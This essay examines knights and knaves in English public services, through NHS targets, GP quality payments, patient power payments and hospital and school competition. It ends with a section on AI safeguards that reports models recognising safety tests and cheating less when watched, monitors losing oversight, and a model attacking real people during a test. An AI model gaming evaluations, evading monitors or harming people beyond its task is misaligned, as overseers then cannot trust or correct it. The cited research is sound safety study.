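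Performance improved on all ten problems. The share of babies with all their vaccinations by eight months rose from 86 to 94 per cent. There was no comparison group, so Bevan and Scott considered other explanations. Budgets were falling in real terms, which rules out extra money. Managers thought earlier work might explain a little of the rise in vaccination. Police could have lowered recorded crime by dealing with minor offences informally, though an earlier study had found no systematic gaming. Bevan and Scott reasonably concluded that the programme contributed to the improvement, but they could not separate the effect of praise from that of having a target and a deadline.

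Bevan and Scott present praise as a way of encouraging knights, but an official who works for a mention in a report is a knave, like a teacher who works for esteem. Praise is closer to a robust policy than to a reward for virtue, because it can appeal to both knights and knaves. It may also do less harm than a bonus to a knight's idea of why she does the job. Bevan and Scott suspect that praise works best in small countries, where an official has a realistic chance of being noticed.

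According to Bevan and Scott, Le Grand and Michael Barber, who ran Blair's delivery unit, both thought targets had taken English services from "awful" to "adequate" but could not make them good. Once a hospital's waiting times are below the limit, targets give it no reason to shorten them further.

### Paying family doctors for quality

Hospital managers faced disgrace if they missed their targets, but GPs could earn money for meeting theirs under a new contract in 2004. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, practices throughout the United Kingdom could earn up to 1,050 points for meeting 146 indicators, which covered the care of ten long-term conditions, the organisation of the practice and patients' experience. From the second year a point was worth roughly £125 to an average practice, so a full score was worth about £130,000.

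Payment for each clinical indicator depended on the share of eligible patients for whom the practice met it. Controlling blood pressure in patients with hypertension, for instance, was worth up to 56 points, or about £7,000. Payment started once the practice had controlled it in 25 per cent of these patients and stopped rising at 70 per cent. A knave would therefore lose interest in the remaining 30 per cent, who might be the hardest to treat. Practices could also exclude patients who refused treatment or for whom it was unsuitable. Doctors therefore did not have to press treatment on a dying patient to earn a point, but they could also raise their scores by excluding patients instead of treating them.

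The government had expected practices to earn about three-quarters of the points, but in the first year they earned more than nine-tenths. Tim Doran and colleagues, in *Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (2006), found that a typical English practice had excluded only about 6 per cent of patients, and that about one practice in a hundred had excluded more than 15 per cent. Most GPs do not seem to have exploited the most obvious loophole, which was to exclude patients to raise their scores, though high scores alone do not show that the money improved care.

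Care was already improving before the contract, and Stephen Campbell and colleagues allowed for this in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (2009) by examining records from 42 practices in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. Care for asthma and diabetes improved faster just after the payments began, while care for heart disease kept improving at its earlier rate. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three conditions. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time. Many patients value this continuity, but practices earned no points for it.

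Unpaid work suffered somewhat. Campbell and colleagues found that care outside the scheme had got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease by 2007. In a larger study, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Doran and colleagues compared 23 paid activities with 19 unpaid ones. After three years, performance on the unpaid activities was slightly below what earlier trends would have predicted. A GP has about ten minutes with each patient. If she spends two of them on questions that the computer prompts her to ask, she has less time for whatever the patient came about, whether she is a knight or a knave.

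The effect on health is less certain. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK*, compared British death rates with those of other rich countries and found no clear reduction in deaths from the conditions the scheme covered. A modest benefit would be hard to detect in national death rates, but one might have hoped for a larger benefit from a scheme that cost about £1 billion a year.

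In 2014 the government stopped paying GPs for some indicators, which showed what they would do without the money. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), Mark Minchin and colleagues followed twelve of these indicators in more than 2,800 English practices. Recorded performance fell on every one. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had lifestyle advice on record dropped by 62 percentage points. Thyroid tests, which laboratories record automatically, fell by only 12 points, but that fall must have been real. Much of the drop in lifestyle advice was probably in recording advice rather than giving it, and some of the earlier rise may have been box-ticking.

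Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016, while England kept most of it. Three years later, Scottish practices had fallen behind English ones on ten of sixteen indicators, according to Daniel Morales and colleagues (2023) in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*. The gap was about 40 percentage points for mental health care plans and 23 for diabetic foot checks. A missed foot check can lead to an amputation, so the decline in these checks is harder to dismiss as a matter of paperwork.

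These falls could mean that payment had crowded out the doctors' altruism, but doctors who had always cared more about money would also stop doing unpaid work. If crowding out had occurred, performance would end up lower than it was before anyone paid for it, and neither study's data go back far enough to check. Some knights may also have dropped a task because the end of the payment suggested that experts no longer thought it worthwhile.

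Payment for quality has looked more successful in hospitals when it rewards a few actions that staff can control. Under "best practice tariffs", a hospital earns more if its care meets set standards, such as operating promptly on a broken hip. The government's *Impact statement 10 year health plan* cites research on these payments for hip fractures. The share of patients who had a timely operation rose by 15 percentage points, the average stay fell by 2.7 days, and deaths within a year, which had been rising slowly, fell. A national audit of hip fracture care had begun in 2007, so publicity may explain some of the improvement.

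### Letting patients withhold part of the fee

In July 2025 the government published a ten-year plan for the health service in England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025). The plan proposed trying what ministers call "patient power payments", in which patients would decide whether a provider receives a percentage of its fee or the money goes to a regional improvement fund.

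This is an unusual form of voice. A woman who withholds the money does not go elsewhere or get better treatment herself, so she has less power than a queen who can choose her hospital. But her opinion now costs the hospital money. This form of voice may also be fairer than a letter of complaint. According to a written parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services*, somebody will contact patients after their care, so providers will not have to wait for them to come forward. Answering a question takes less confidence than starting a dispute, though patients who speak little English or distrust officials may still not reply.

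The government warns in its impact statement that providers could face "perverse incentives" to improve the most visible parts of care, and that the worst services could lose the most unless the improvement funds went to them. A hospital would also have spent money treating the patient before it learned that it would not receive the full fee.

The first trial is in gynaecology. Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, announced it in April 2026 in *Women's voices to be at the heart of renewed health strategy* (2026), where he promised to hit medical misogyny "where it hurts - the wallet". The same strategy promised a new standard of pain relief for procedures such as hysteroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the womb. In its briefing *Patient Power Payments* (2026), Picker, a charity that runs the NHS patient surveys, put the pilot in 2026/27 and expected recommendations in the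 payment rules for 2028/29, due in early 2028. It noted that withheld fees in the pilot will now pay for improvements to the same services instead of going to a regional fund.

Doctors' representatives dislike the idea. In *Patient power payments risk driving defensive medicine in the NHS*, Holden (2026) reported a survey by the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland, which gives doctors legal protection. Among doctors in England, 57 per cent said the payments would make them more likely to practise defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky procedures. Nearly four in ten said they would consider doing less NHS work. Doctors who oppose a policy have a reason to predict that it will go badly, as the consultants' leaders had when they defended bonuses, so these figures are better evidence of doctors' hostility to the payments than of how they would behave.

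Streeting has since left the post, and Yvette Cooper became health secretary in July 2026. She wanted to repair relations with doctors, according to Redacción Médica's *Yvette Cooper, ministra de Sanidad de Reino Unido* (2026), which may make a fight over their fees less attractive. But Burnham's government has kept the ten-year plan. Smyth, a health minister, still described it as the blueprint for the service in a speech on 26 November, *Improving accountability in NHS to win public trust* (2026). In its *2026/27 NHS Payment Scheme*, NHS England also expected the proposals for 2027 to include some use of payment to strengthen patients' voice.

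Current policy draws on all four of Le Grand's models. Smyth promised local leaders more power and flexibility, which relies on trust, but also a system for barring managers guilty of serious misconduct. She also celebrated meeting a target in March 2026 for 65 per cent of patients to be waiting less than 18 weeks. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) would abolish NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, and shift power to the organisations that treat patients. Patients still have a right to choose a hospital, but only one GP in ten thinks choice works well in practice, according to a survey cited in Potter's *Before Patient Power Payments*. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judged that performance had stabilised, but that the government was making too many competing demands to achieve any of its goals.

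### A knight and a knave in the same clinic

In a hypothetical example of patient power payments, a clinic treats 1,000 women a year for a fee of £500 each, and each woman can withhold £50 of that fee. Many find the staff rushed and the procedures painful, and 300 withhold the money, so the clinic loses £15,000.

Longer appointments and proper pain relief would cost £25,000 a year and halve the number of women who withhold part of the clinic's fee. That would recover only £7,500, so a knave managing the clinic would not make these changes. For £2,000, he could instead have someone ring each woman, ask how she is and mention how much the clinic depends on its full fee. If this persuaded 100 of the 300 women to release the money, he would recover £5,000 and gain £3,000 after paying for the calls, without reducing any woman's pain.

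A knight in charge of the clinic would like to provide the pain relief whatever it earns. Under the original plan, the payments could make this harder, because £15,000 would leave her budget for a regional fund. Under the pilot, the same £15,000 could cover three-fifths of the cost. But if the improvement works and only 150 women withhold the next year, there will be only £7,500 to keep it going. Picker also asks whether anyone will reserve the money for improvements, since it could otherwise go into the hospital's general budget.

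The change that helps the knight also weakens the pressure on the knave. If withheld fees return to his clinic, it keeps the money and he loses only some control over how to spend it. Sending the fees to a regional fund would penalise him more effectively, but it would also harm every woman who uses his clinic. The government could avoid this by returning the money only to clinics with a credible plan for using it, but someone would have to judge the plans, which would bring back inspection.

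The payment would work best on things that cost little and that a patient can judge better than anyone else, such as whether the doctor listened and whether anybody offered her pain relief. If pain relief alone cost £4,000 a year and persuaded 100 more women to release the fee, even the knave would provide it. A patient is a much poorer judge of whether she needed the procedure, so a good doctor who refuses a useless operation may lose part of the fee, while a knave who agrees to it keeps all of it.

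Patients have motives too. Picker points out that some might withhold the money after good care because they like the idea of an improvement fund. Others might release it after bad care to avoid taking money from the NHS. Campaigners could also urge a clinic's patients to withhold it as a group. A woman who wants to help the next patient could reasonably decide either way, so the clinic's manager would not learn from her decision how well the staff had treated her.

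## What choice and competition did in English hospitals and schools

Le Grand argued that a quasi-market needs certain conditions to work. His 2011 list includes alternatives for users, a way for providers to enter and leave, good information about quality, providers who want to keep their business, and little scope for cream-skimming. England has tried enough kinds of quasi-market to provide some evidence on whether they meet these conditions.

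### Competing on price

When NHS hospitals competed for contracts in the 1990s, they negotiated with buyers over price as well as quality, but buyers could find out very little about quality.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals' death rates from heart attacks between 1991 and 1999. Their measures of competition were based on the number of hospitals within thirty minutes' drive. A city hospital with many neighbours differs from a rural one in other ways too, so they also used changes in government policy. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraged it after that. If competition affected death rates, the gap between hospitals with many neighbours and those with few should have widened and then narrowed.

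Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by advances in treatment. But Propper and colleagues also found that competition shortened waiting times, which buyers could easily observe. They concluded that hospitals had let quality fall where nobody was measuring it.

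Chalkley and Malcomson had left this bidding problem for future research. Suppose good care costs £5,000 per operation and poor care £4,000, and the health authority cannot tell which it is getting. A knave can win the contract at £4,500 and make £500 on each patient by providing poor care, while a knight who insists on good care has to charge at least £5,000.

The heart attack deaths do not show that hospital managers were knaves, because a knight with a limited budget might also have moved nurses from the heart ward to the operating theatres if buyers kept asking for shorter waits. Propper and colleagues accepted that overall quality might even have risen, if the services hospitals were competing on improved more than emergency care worsened.

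### Competing at a fixed price

The market of the 2000s had different rules. From 2006, GPs had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of four or five hospitals, and from 2008 patients could choose any hospital that met NHS standards and accepted the NHS price. The government also phased in a fixed price for each type of treatment, based on hospitals' average costs in earlier years. A new booking system showed waiting times, and a website launched in 2007 gave death and infection rates.

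Hospitals had reasons to attract patients. Successful ones could apply to become "foundation trusts", which were allowed to keep their surpluses, and managers whose hospitals performed badly could lose their jobs.

A fixed price stops hospitals from competing on price, but they may still be tempted to skimp on care. If the price in the example is £5,500, the hospital makes £500 on each patient who gets good care and £1,500 on each who gets poor care. A hospital that attracts 100 patients with poor care earns £150,000, so a knave will provide good care only if doing so would attract more than 300 patients. Competition at a fixed price therefore improves a knave's behaviour only if the price exceeds the cost of good care and enough patients respond to quality.

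In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) tested whether hospitals improved, using the records of more than 400,000 heart attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. The reform applied everywhere, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. But a right to choose means more to someone with five hospitals nearby than to someone with one, so they compared areas with more and less potential competition and checked whether the trend in deaths within 30 days changed after mid-2006.

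Death rates had been falling at similar speeds in more and less competitive areas before the reform, but afterwards they fell faster in the more competitive ones. An increase of one standard deviation in competition, a fairly large difference between areas, was associated with an extra fall of 0.31 percentage points a year. That is about three more survivors per 1,000 patients in the first year, six in the second and so on, compared with an average death rate of 13.8 per cent over the period.

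In *Death by Market Power* (2011), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They measured how concentrated each local market was by squaring each hospital's share of patients and adding the results. One hospital with all the patients scores 1, and four equal hospitals score 0.25. After the reform, a market that was 10 per cent less concentrated had a heart attack death rate about 2.5 per cent lower, or a third of a percentage point on an average rate of 13.2 per cent.

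Gaynor and colleagues also found a smaller reduction in deaths from all causes. Patients in competitive areas left hospital sooner, and the hospitals did not spend more. When the researchers ran the same comparison on 2001 and 2003, before the reform, they found no effect. This makes it less likely that hospitals in competitive areas were already improving faster.

The two studies give very similar estimates, but they are not independent tests, because both examined the same reform over nearly the same years. Anything else that helped heart patients in places with many hospitals after 2006 could have biased both estimates.

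### Can choice help patients who do not choose?

The findings became a political issue in 2011, when the coalition government was trying to pass a bill to extend competition in the NHS. The prime minister, David Cameron, cited the research by Cooper and colleagues in defence of the bill. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) attacked the research in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*.

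Three of the critics, Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012), repeated the attack in a blog post, *Bad science concerning NHS competition*. They quoted Roger Boyle, the government's own adviser on heart disease, who had pointed out that "patients can't choose where to have their heart attack". An ambulance takes them to the nearest suitable hospital. Pollock and colleagues saw no way that letting patients choose a hospital for a hip replacement could save someone with a heart attack. They thought better prevention and new treatments explained the fall in deaths, and that people who live near a hospital may simply do better. They added that fewer than half of patients remembered being offered a choice.

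The researchers had chosen heart attacks because these patients don't choose their hospital, so a hospital has little control over who arrives. Good results from planned operations may just mean that a hospital is attracting healthier people. Bloom, Cooper and colleagues explained in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)* that competition for planned operations puts pressure on managers, who then run the whole hospital better. They had controlled for angioplasty, the main new treatment, and Gaynor and colleagues had found a reduction in deaths even when they left out heart attacks. Competition could have an effect even if no patients moved, because managers might respond to the threat of losing them.

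Other research by some of the same economists supports the explanation about management. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so governments avoid it in constituencies where a few votes could change the result. Hospitals in these constituencies therefore have more neighbours, for reasons unrelated to their quality. Bloom and colleagues found that hospitals with more neighbours for this political reason had better managers, and that better-managed hospitals had fewer heart attack deaths. The research depends on a failure of one of Le Grand's conditions, since inefficient hospitals could hardly leave the market if ministers were afraid to close them.

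The reply answers the claim that there is no possible mechanism. It is less convincing as a defence of using heart attack deaths to measure everything a hospital does, because a hospital can have an excellent emergency department and a poor orthopaedic ward. A writer for the Health Foundation, a charity that studies health care, also thought that the researchers had made dubious assumptions about hospital records and that competition might have a marginal benefit at best.

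Le Grand defended Labour's reforms, which he had helped to develop. In *A much maligned reform of hospitals is working* (Le Grand, 2011), he argued that they had led to better care and greater efficiency, but advised the coalition to drop its own bill. In his reply to Pollock on an LSE blog, he wrote that the gains were smaller than he would have liked, perhaps because the reforms had not gone far enough. That may be true, but a supporter of almost any policy could explain a small effect in the same way.

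Cooper and his co-authors also replied to Pollock there. On the LSE blog, they complained that critics had given no theory of how competition at a fixed price could make care worse. But some of the economists had used the 1990s results to argue against letting hospitals compete on price, and according to Bloom and colleagues, this was partly why the government removed price competition from the bill.

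### Hips, knees and hospitals that lose money

Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani presented a theory of how fixed-price competition could lower quality, and evidence that it had, in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (2020). They studied planned operations, for which hospitals do compete. They compared hospitals that had many rivals before 2006 with hospitals that had few, and measured how the difference in quality changed between 2002/3 and 2010/11. Their main measure of quality was whether a patient returned to hospital as an emergency within 28 days of going home. They also allowed for the possibility that sicker patients had started to choose different hospitals.

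After the reform, hospitals with more rivals got worse at hip and knee replacements relative to hospitals with fewer. The risk of emergency readmission after a hip replacement rose by 0.57 percentage points at a hospital facing average competition, compared with one that had no rivals, against a pre-reform average of 5.7 per cent. For knees the rise was 0.30 points, against an average of 1.7 per cent. Each additional rival was also associated with waits that were 5.5 per cent longer for hips and 6.5 per cent longer for knees. Competition had no clear effect on heart bypass operations.

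Moscelli and colleagues suggested that the fixed price was too low. In the two years for which they had figures, hospitals lost an average of £750 on each knee replacement, £485 on each hip replacement and £370 on each bypass, so they had no financial reason to attract more of these patients.

In their theory, a hospital that cares about waiting times keeps admitting patients even when the next one costs more to treat than the price the hospital receives. Suppose treating one more patient costs £5,900 and the price is £5,500, so the hospital loses £400. Before the reform, better aftercare would have attracted ten more patients and added £4,000 to the hospital's losses. Once patients can choose freely, the same aftercare attracts thirty and adds £12,000. The aftercare does each patient as much good as before, but the hospital now loses three times as much on the extra patients it attracts,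 so even a knight may decide to spend the money on another ward.

A hospital that cared only about profit, by contrast, would in this model stop admitting patients once the next one cost more than the price. It would still have a queue, so it would not need to attract patients and would provide the lowest quality it could get away with, both before and after the reform. Competition would therefore make the knight's hospital worse without making the knave's any better, which is the opposite of what Le Grand wanted. The prediction about the knight is definite only under strong simplifying assumptions. Under weaker ones, she could either raise or lower quality in response to competition.

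The figures on losses give this explanation only modest support. They are rough averages, whereas the theory depends on the cost of one more patient. They also differ by only £115 between hip surgery, where quality fell, and bypasses, where it did not. Hospitals with more rivals shortened stays after hip and knee surgery more than other hospitals did, so some patients may have gone home too early.

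Alternatively, managers may have moved effort from planned operations to emergencies. Moscelli and colleagues applied their method to emergency patients and found, as the earlier studies had, that deaths from heart attacks fell more in competitive areas. Deaths after hip fractures did too. The studies therefore differ only on what heart attack deaths show about the rest of the hospital. Moscelli and colleagues found hardly any connection between a hospital's heart attack death rate and the quality of its planned surgery. They thought the lives saved in emergencies probably outweighed the harm to hip and knee patients.

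Norway had a similar experience. Wuebker (2022), in *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, describes research on a 2001 reform that let Norwegians choose their hospital. Competition reduced deaths from heart attacks and from all causes, but more patients were readmitted. A wider review by Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, found 14 studies published since 2015. Eight linked competition to better care, one linked it to worse care, and five found mixed results or no effect. The studies covered different countries, treatments and payment rules, so the share with positive results is not a good estimate of the chance that competition will work in a new place.

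### Letting new providers in

New hospitals rarely enter the market on their own, so from 2003 the English government invited private companies to run surgical centres for NHS patients who needed routine operations such as hip replacements and cataract removal. It placed the centres mainly where waiting times were long.

Cooper, Gibbons and Skellern (2016), in *Does Competition from Private Surgical Centres Improve Public Hospitals' Performance?*, compared NHS hospitals near the first of these centres with hospitals further away. They measured how long hip and knee patients spent in hospital before their operation, a wait that well-organised hospitals keep short. It fell by 16 per cent at hospitals near a new centre, relative to the others. The share of patients operated on the day they arrived rose by 24 percentage points.

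But the NHS hospitals also ended up with sicker patients. On a standard index of other illnesses, the average patient's health was 12 per cent worse. The centres had no intensive care units, and their contracts let them turn away people with serious health problems. In 2010, 20 per cent of hip replacement patients at NHS hospitals had a severe or life-threatening general illness, compared with 6 per cent at the centres.

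Cream-skimming like this can turn a fair fixed price into an unfair one. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients are otherwise healthy and cost £5,000 each to treat, and 20 are frail and cost £7,000 each. The government sets the price at the average cost, £5,400. A private centre then takes 40 of the healthy patients and makes a £16,000 profit. The NHS hospital treats the other 60 patients at a cost of £340,000, receives £324,000 and loses £16,000, though it is as efficient as before.

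A manager who is a knight could also cause this loss, because a centre without intensive care should send frail patients elsewhere. The government could prevent the loss by paying £5,000 for healthy patients and £7,000 for frail ones, if it could tell them apart as well as the surgeons can.

The early centres put pressure on neighbouring hospitals but were under little pressure to compete themselves. The government paid them, on average, 11 per cent more per operation than NHS hospitals and guaranteed their income however few patients came.

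### Schools that compete for pupils

English schools have operated under a quasi-market since the Education Reform Act of 1988, which introduced "open enrolment" and tied budgets to pupil numbers. The government began publishing league tables of exam results in 1992. If each pupil brings in £5,000, a school that loses ten pupils loses £50,000, but it may still need the same teachers and heating. Schools therefore have a strong incentive to keep pupils, and those that lose them may soon find it harder to improve.

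Stephen Gibbons, Stephen Machin and Olmo Silva tested whether this pressure raised attainment in English primary schools in *Choice, Competition, and Pupil Achievement* (2008). Schools with more rivals did slightly better, but that may be because good schools and ambitious parents end up in the same places. The researchers therefore compared schools close to the boundaries between local education authorities with similar schools further away. Few families send a child across a boundary, so schools close to one have fewer real competitors. In this comparison, competition had little effect on attainment in most schools, but it seemed to raise results in faith schools that controlled their own admissions.

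The exception could mean that competition works when heads are free to respond to it. But control over admissions also lets a school cream-skim, so these schools' results are not the best evidence that competition improves teaching.

Evidence that pupils are sorted between schools by family income has been easier to find than evidence of higher attainment. In *Selective Comprehensives* (2017), the Sutton Trust, an education charity, found that 9.4 per cent of pupils at the 500 comprehensive schools with the best exam results received free school meals, a common measure of poverty, compared with 17.2 per cent at the average comprehensive. About half of the gap arose because the best schools tend to be in better-off neighbourhoods, and the other half because they took a smaller proportion of poor children than lived nearby.

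Competition between schools did not create all of this sorting. When a school has more applicants than places, it often gives priority to the children who live closest. Gibbons, Machin and Silva found in a later study, *Valuing School Quality Using Boundary Discontinuities* (2013), that parents would pay about 3 per cent more for a house if the local primary school was one standard deviation better. On a £300,000 house that is £9,000. Le Grand had argued against assigning children to their local school because it led to this kind of selection by house price. Open enrolment removes that selection only where good schools have room for children from further away.

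In *The Impact of School Choice on Sorting by Ability and Socioeconomic Factors in English Secondary Education*, Simon Burgess and colleagues compared the mix of pupils in secondary schools with the mix in the surrounding neighbourhoods, to see what choice adds to sorting by neighbourhood. Schools were more divided by ability and poverty, relative to their neighbourhoods, where families had more schools within reach. This is only an association, since cities with many schools differ in other ways. But it suggests that some parents use choice to leave local schools while poorer families stay, so choice may replace sorting by neighbourhood with another kind of sorting.

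Governments have tried to limit cream-skimming by schools through law and funding. A 2006 Act banned most state schools from interviewing applicants, because interviews help schools identify parents who will help with homework. The pupil premium, introduced in 2011, gives schools extra money for each poor pupil. LSE describes the premium in an account of research by Le Grand's team, who recognised that choice might lead schools to discriminate against children from low-income families.

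If a poor child needs £800 of extra teaching, a head teacher who is a knave would rather admit somebody else. A premium of £1,000 gives him a reason to admit her, and gives a knight the money to teach her well. But the knave receives the £1,000 whether or not she gets the extra teaching, and he may still prefer another child if her exam results are likely to lower his school's place in the league table.

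The most recent large change in English schooling is the growth of academies, state schools run by independent trusts instead of local councils. In *The Introduction of Academy Schools to England's Education* (2019), Andrew Eyles and Stephen Machin compared the early academies, which mostly replaced struggling secondary schools, with schools that became academies later. Results improved at the early academies, even among pupils who had enrolled before the change, so a better intake cannot be the whole explanation. Eyles, Machin and Sandra McNally found no such improvement in primary schools that became academies after 2010 (*Unexpected School Reform*, 2017). Both studies tested independence from the council more than competition, though new management at a failing school comes close to the exit and entry that Le Grand thought a quasi-market needed.

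Academies also decide their own admissions, within national rules. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which the government introduced in December 2024, proposed to make them cooperate with councils over places. If a national adjudicator upheld an objection to the number of pupils a school planned to admit, the bill would let the adjudicator set the number instead. This could stop a popular school from expanding and taking pupils from a neighbour, but the popular school would then have to turn more parents away.

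### How many people really choose?

Hospital patients still often have no choice in practice. In the 2026 GP Patient Survey, 31 per cent of people whose GP had referred them to a specialist said they had been offered a choice of provider, and 34 per cent knew they had a right to choose, according to Potter. In a survey for the health department soon after the 2006 reform, 45 per cent recalled being offered a choice. These figures show no sign of progress, but they do not prove a decline because the surveys may have differed in their questions and respondents.

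GPs are supposed to offer the choice, but only a third of those in the poll that Picker discusses said they regularly talked about it when referring patients. They blamed short appointments, complicated referral systems and poor information. A GP with ten minutes to see a patient may reasonably spend all of them on the medical problem.

Yet patients' behaviour did change after 2006. Moscelli and colleagues found that the share of NHS hip and knee patients who went to their nearest hospital fell from just under 70 per cent in 2002/3 to just over 46 per cent in 2010/11. New private centres account for some of this change, because they gave patients more places to go. Gaynor and colleagues found that hospitals with low death rates gained more patients than hospitals with high ones, and that their patients travelled further.

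This can happen without patients studying death rates themselves. An average practice sends about six people a year for hip replacements, so a GP can learn which hospitals do them well. This helps meet Le Grand's condition about information, though a patient whose GP picks a better hospital without asking her is still a pawn.

Most people still care a great deal about distance. Moscelli and colleagues cite estimates that a 10 per cent improvement in quality attracts only about 1 per cent more patients for hip replacements and heart bypasses. A hospital that does 400 hip replacements a year would gain four patients. If it made £500 on each, the extra £2,000 would hardly pay for the improvement. A manager who thinks only about money therefore has little reason to improve quality. The improvements in heart attack care are easier to explain if managers also cared about their hospital's reputation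 or their patients, or if they feared larger losses than they were likely to suffer.

### What the studies can reveal about motives

These studies compared deaths, emergency returns to hospital and exam results in places with more and less competition, but none of them observed motives. A direct test of robustness would measure motives first and then check whether competition had the same effect on knights and knaves. Finding that competition reduced heart attack deaths on average is weaker evidence, because the average could combine a large improvement among knaves with a small deterioration among knights. A region with more knights in its hospitals would then do worse under the same policy.

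The theories behind the studies predict that the result depends heavily on the price.

| Payment for treatment | What a knave is likely to do | What a knight is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated price, quality hard to see | Cut quality to offer a lower price | Lose contracts, or cut quality to keep them |
| Fixed price above the cost of good care | Improve quality if enough patients would leave | Use the surplus to treat patients well |
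| Fixed price below the cost of good care | Avoid patients or skimp | Treat them at a loss, until quality falls or waits grow |

Only the middle row can plausibly be called robust, and only where patients respond to quality. In the other two rows, knightly and knavish hospitals alike can give poor care, and an outsider who saw it would learn little about the cause. The rise in emergency returns after hip replacements, for example, could be due to a knave discharging patients early to save money or a knight needing their beds for others.

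Even the model that Moscelli and colleagues used to explain their results does not separate knights from knaves. A single term covers every reason besides profit for a hospital to want high quality and short waits. They mention altruism, but the term also covers a knave's reasons, such as fear of inspectors, penalties for missing waiting-time targets and managers' worries about their next job.

Ownership is a poor guide to motive, as Kendall's interviews with care home owners suggested, so comparing private and NHS hospitals may not show how motives affect care. Moscelli and colleagues cite earlier research which found that NHS-funded patients were no more likely to return as emergencies after treatment in a private hospital than in an NHS one. If both sectors employ a similar mixture of knights and knaves, the equal results don't show how a hospital staffed only by knights or only by knaves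 would behave.

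## Safeguards for AI systems whose motives are unknown

The studies of hospital competition could measure deaths but not what doctors and managers wanted. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as writing software or managing someone's email, with little human direction. Most agents run on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. Developers can see what an agent does and can often read the reasoning it writes as it works, but they cannot reliably tell from either what it is aiming at or how it would behave in a new situation.

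Some researchers therefore want safeguards that work whatever an AI system is aiming at, which sounds much like a robust policy. They start from the economics of contracts, the law of agency and the study of institutions, whereas Le Grand wrote about doctors, teachers and taxpayers. The analogies below between AI agents and knights or knaves are not the researchers' own.

### Tests that a model may recognise

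A model that works out it is being tested may behave well only because it is being watched, like a knave who looks busy when a manager walks past. Developers may therefore be unable to discover its motives by tempting it and watching what it does.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend. A laboratory in Singapore also found that several Chinese models recognised safety tests and adjusted their behaviour, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

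Developers also use monitors, often other AI models, to review an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and a review of research in *Loss of Oversight*, and predicted that the conditions this oversight depends on would weaken unless developers acted. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected.

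A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, as cheema (2026) complained in an online forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

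In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

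Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models can also look worse in tests than they are. All six models they studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model may therefore fail because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want, so a bad result is no more proof than a good one of whether the model is a knight or a knave.

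Asking an AI model about its motives seems to be no more reliable than asking a professional about theirs. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

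### Designs that do not depend on motive

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules that produce good results when people's preferences are private. The contracts for doctors of unknown altruism are an example. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) extend the theory to AI agents. Their designer does not know what an agent wants, knows or can do. She commits in advance to rewards or permissions under which the agent does best by reporting honestly and then following instructions. They call this a "Humean" view of AI, apparently because it explains behaviour by preferences and beliefs, not because of Hume's advice about knaves.

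In their main examples, the right action is a number, and an agent with a bias of *b* prefers an action *b* units away from it. If the agent takes the action it prefers, the human's loss is *b*². If everybody knows that *b* is 3, a reward that shifts every action down by 3 removes the whole loss of 9. But if *b* is equally likely to be 3 or −3, the average bias is zero and the expected loss is still 9, and shifting every action by the same amount only increases it.

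Bergemann and colleagues distinguish how well aligned an agent is on average from how uncertain the designer is about its bias. They found that improving average alignment makes reducing uncertainty more valuable, and vice versa. A hospital manager who suspects that a doctor is a knave at least knows roughly which way the doctor is biased, towards money or leisure.

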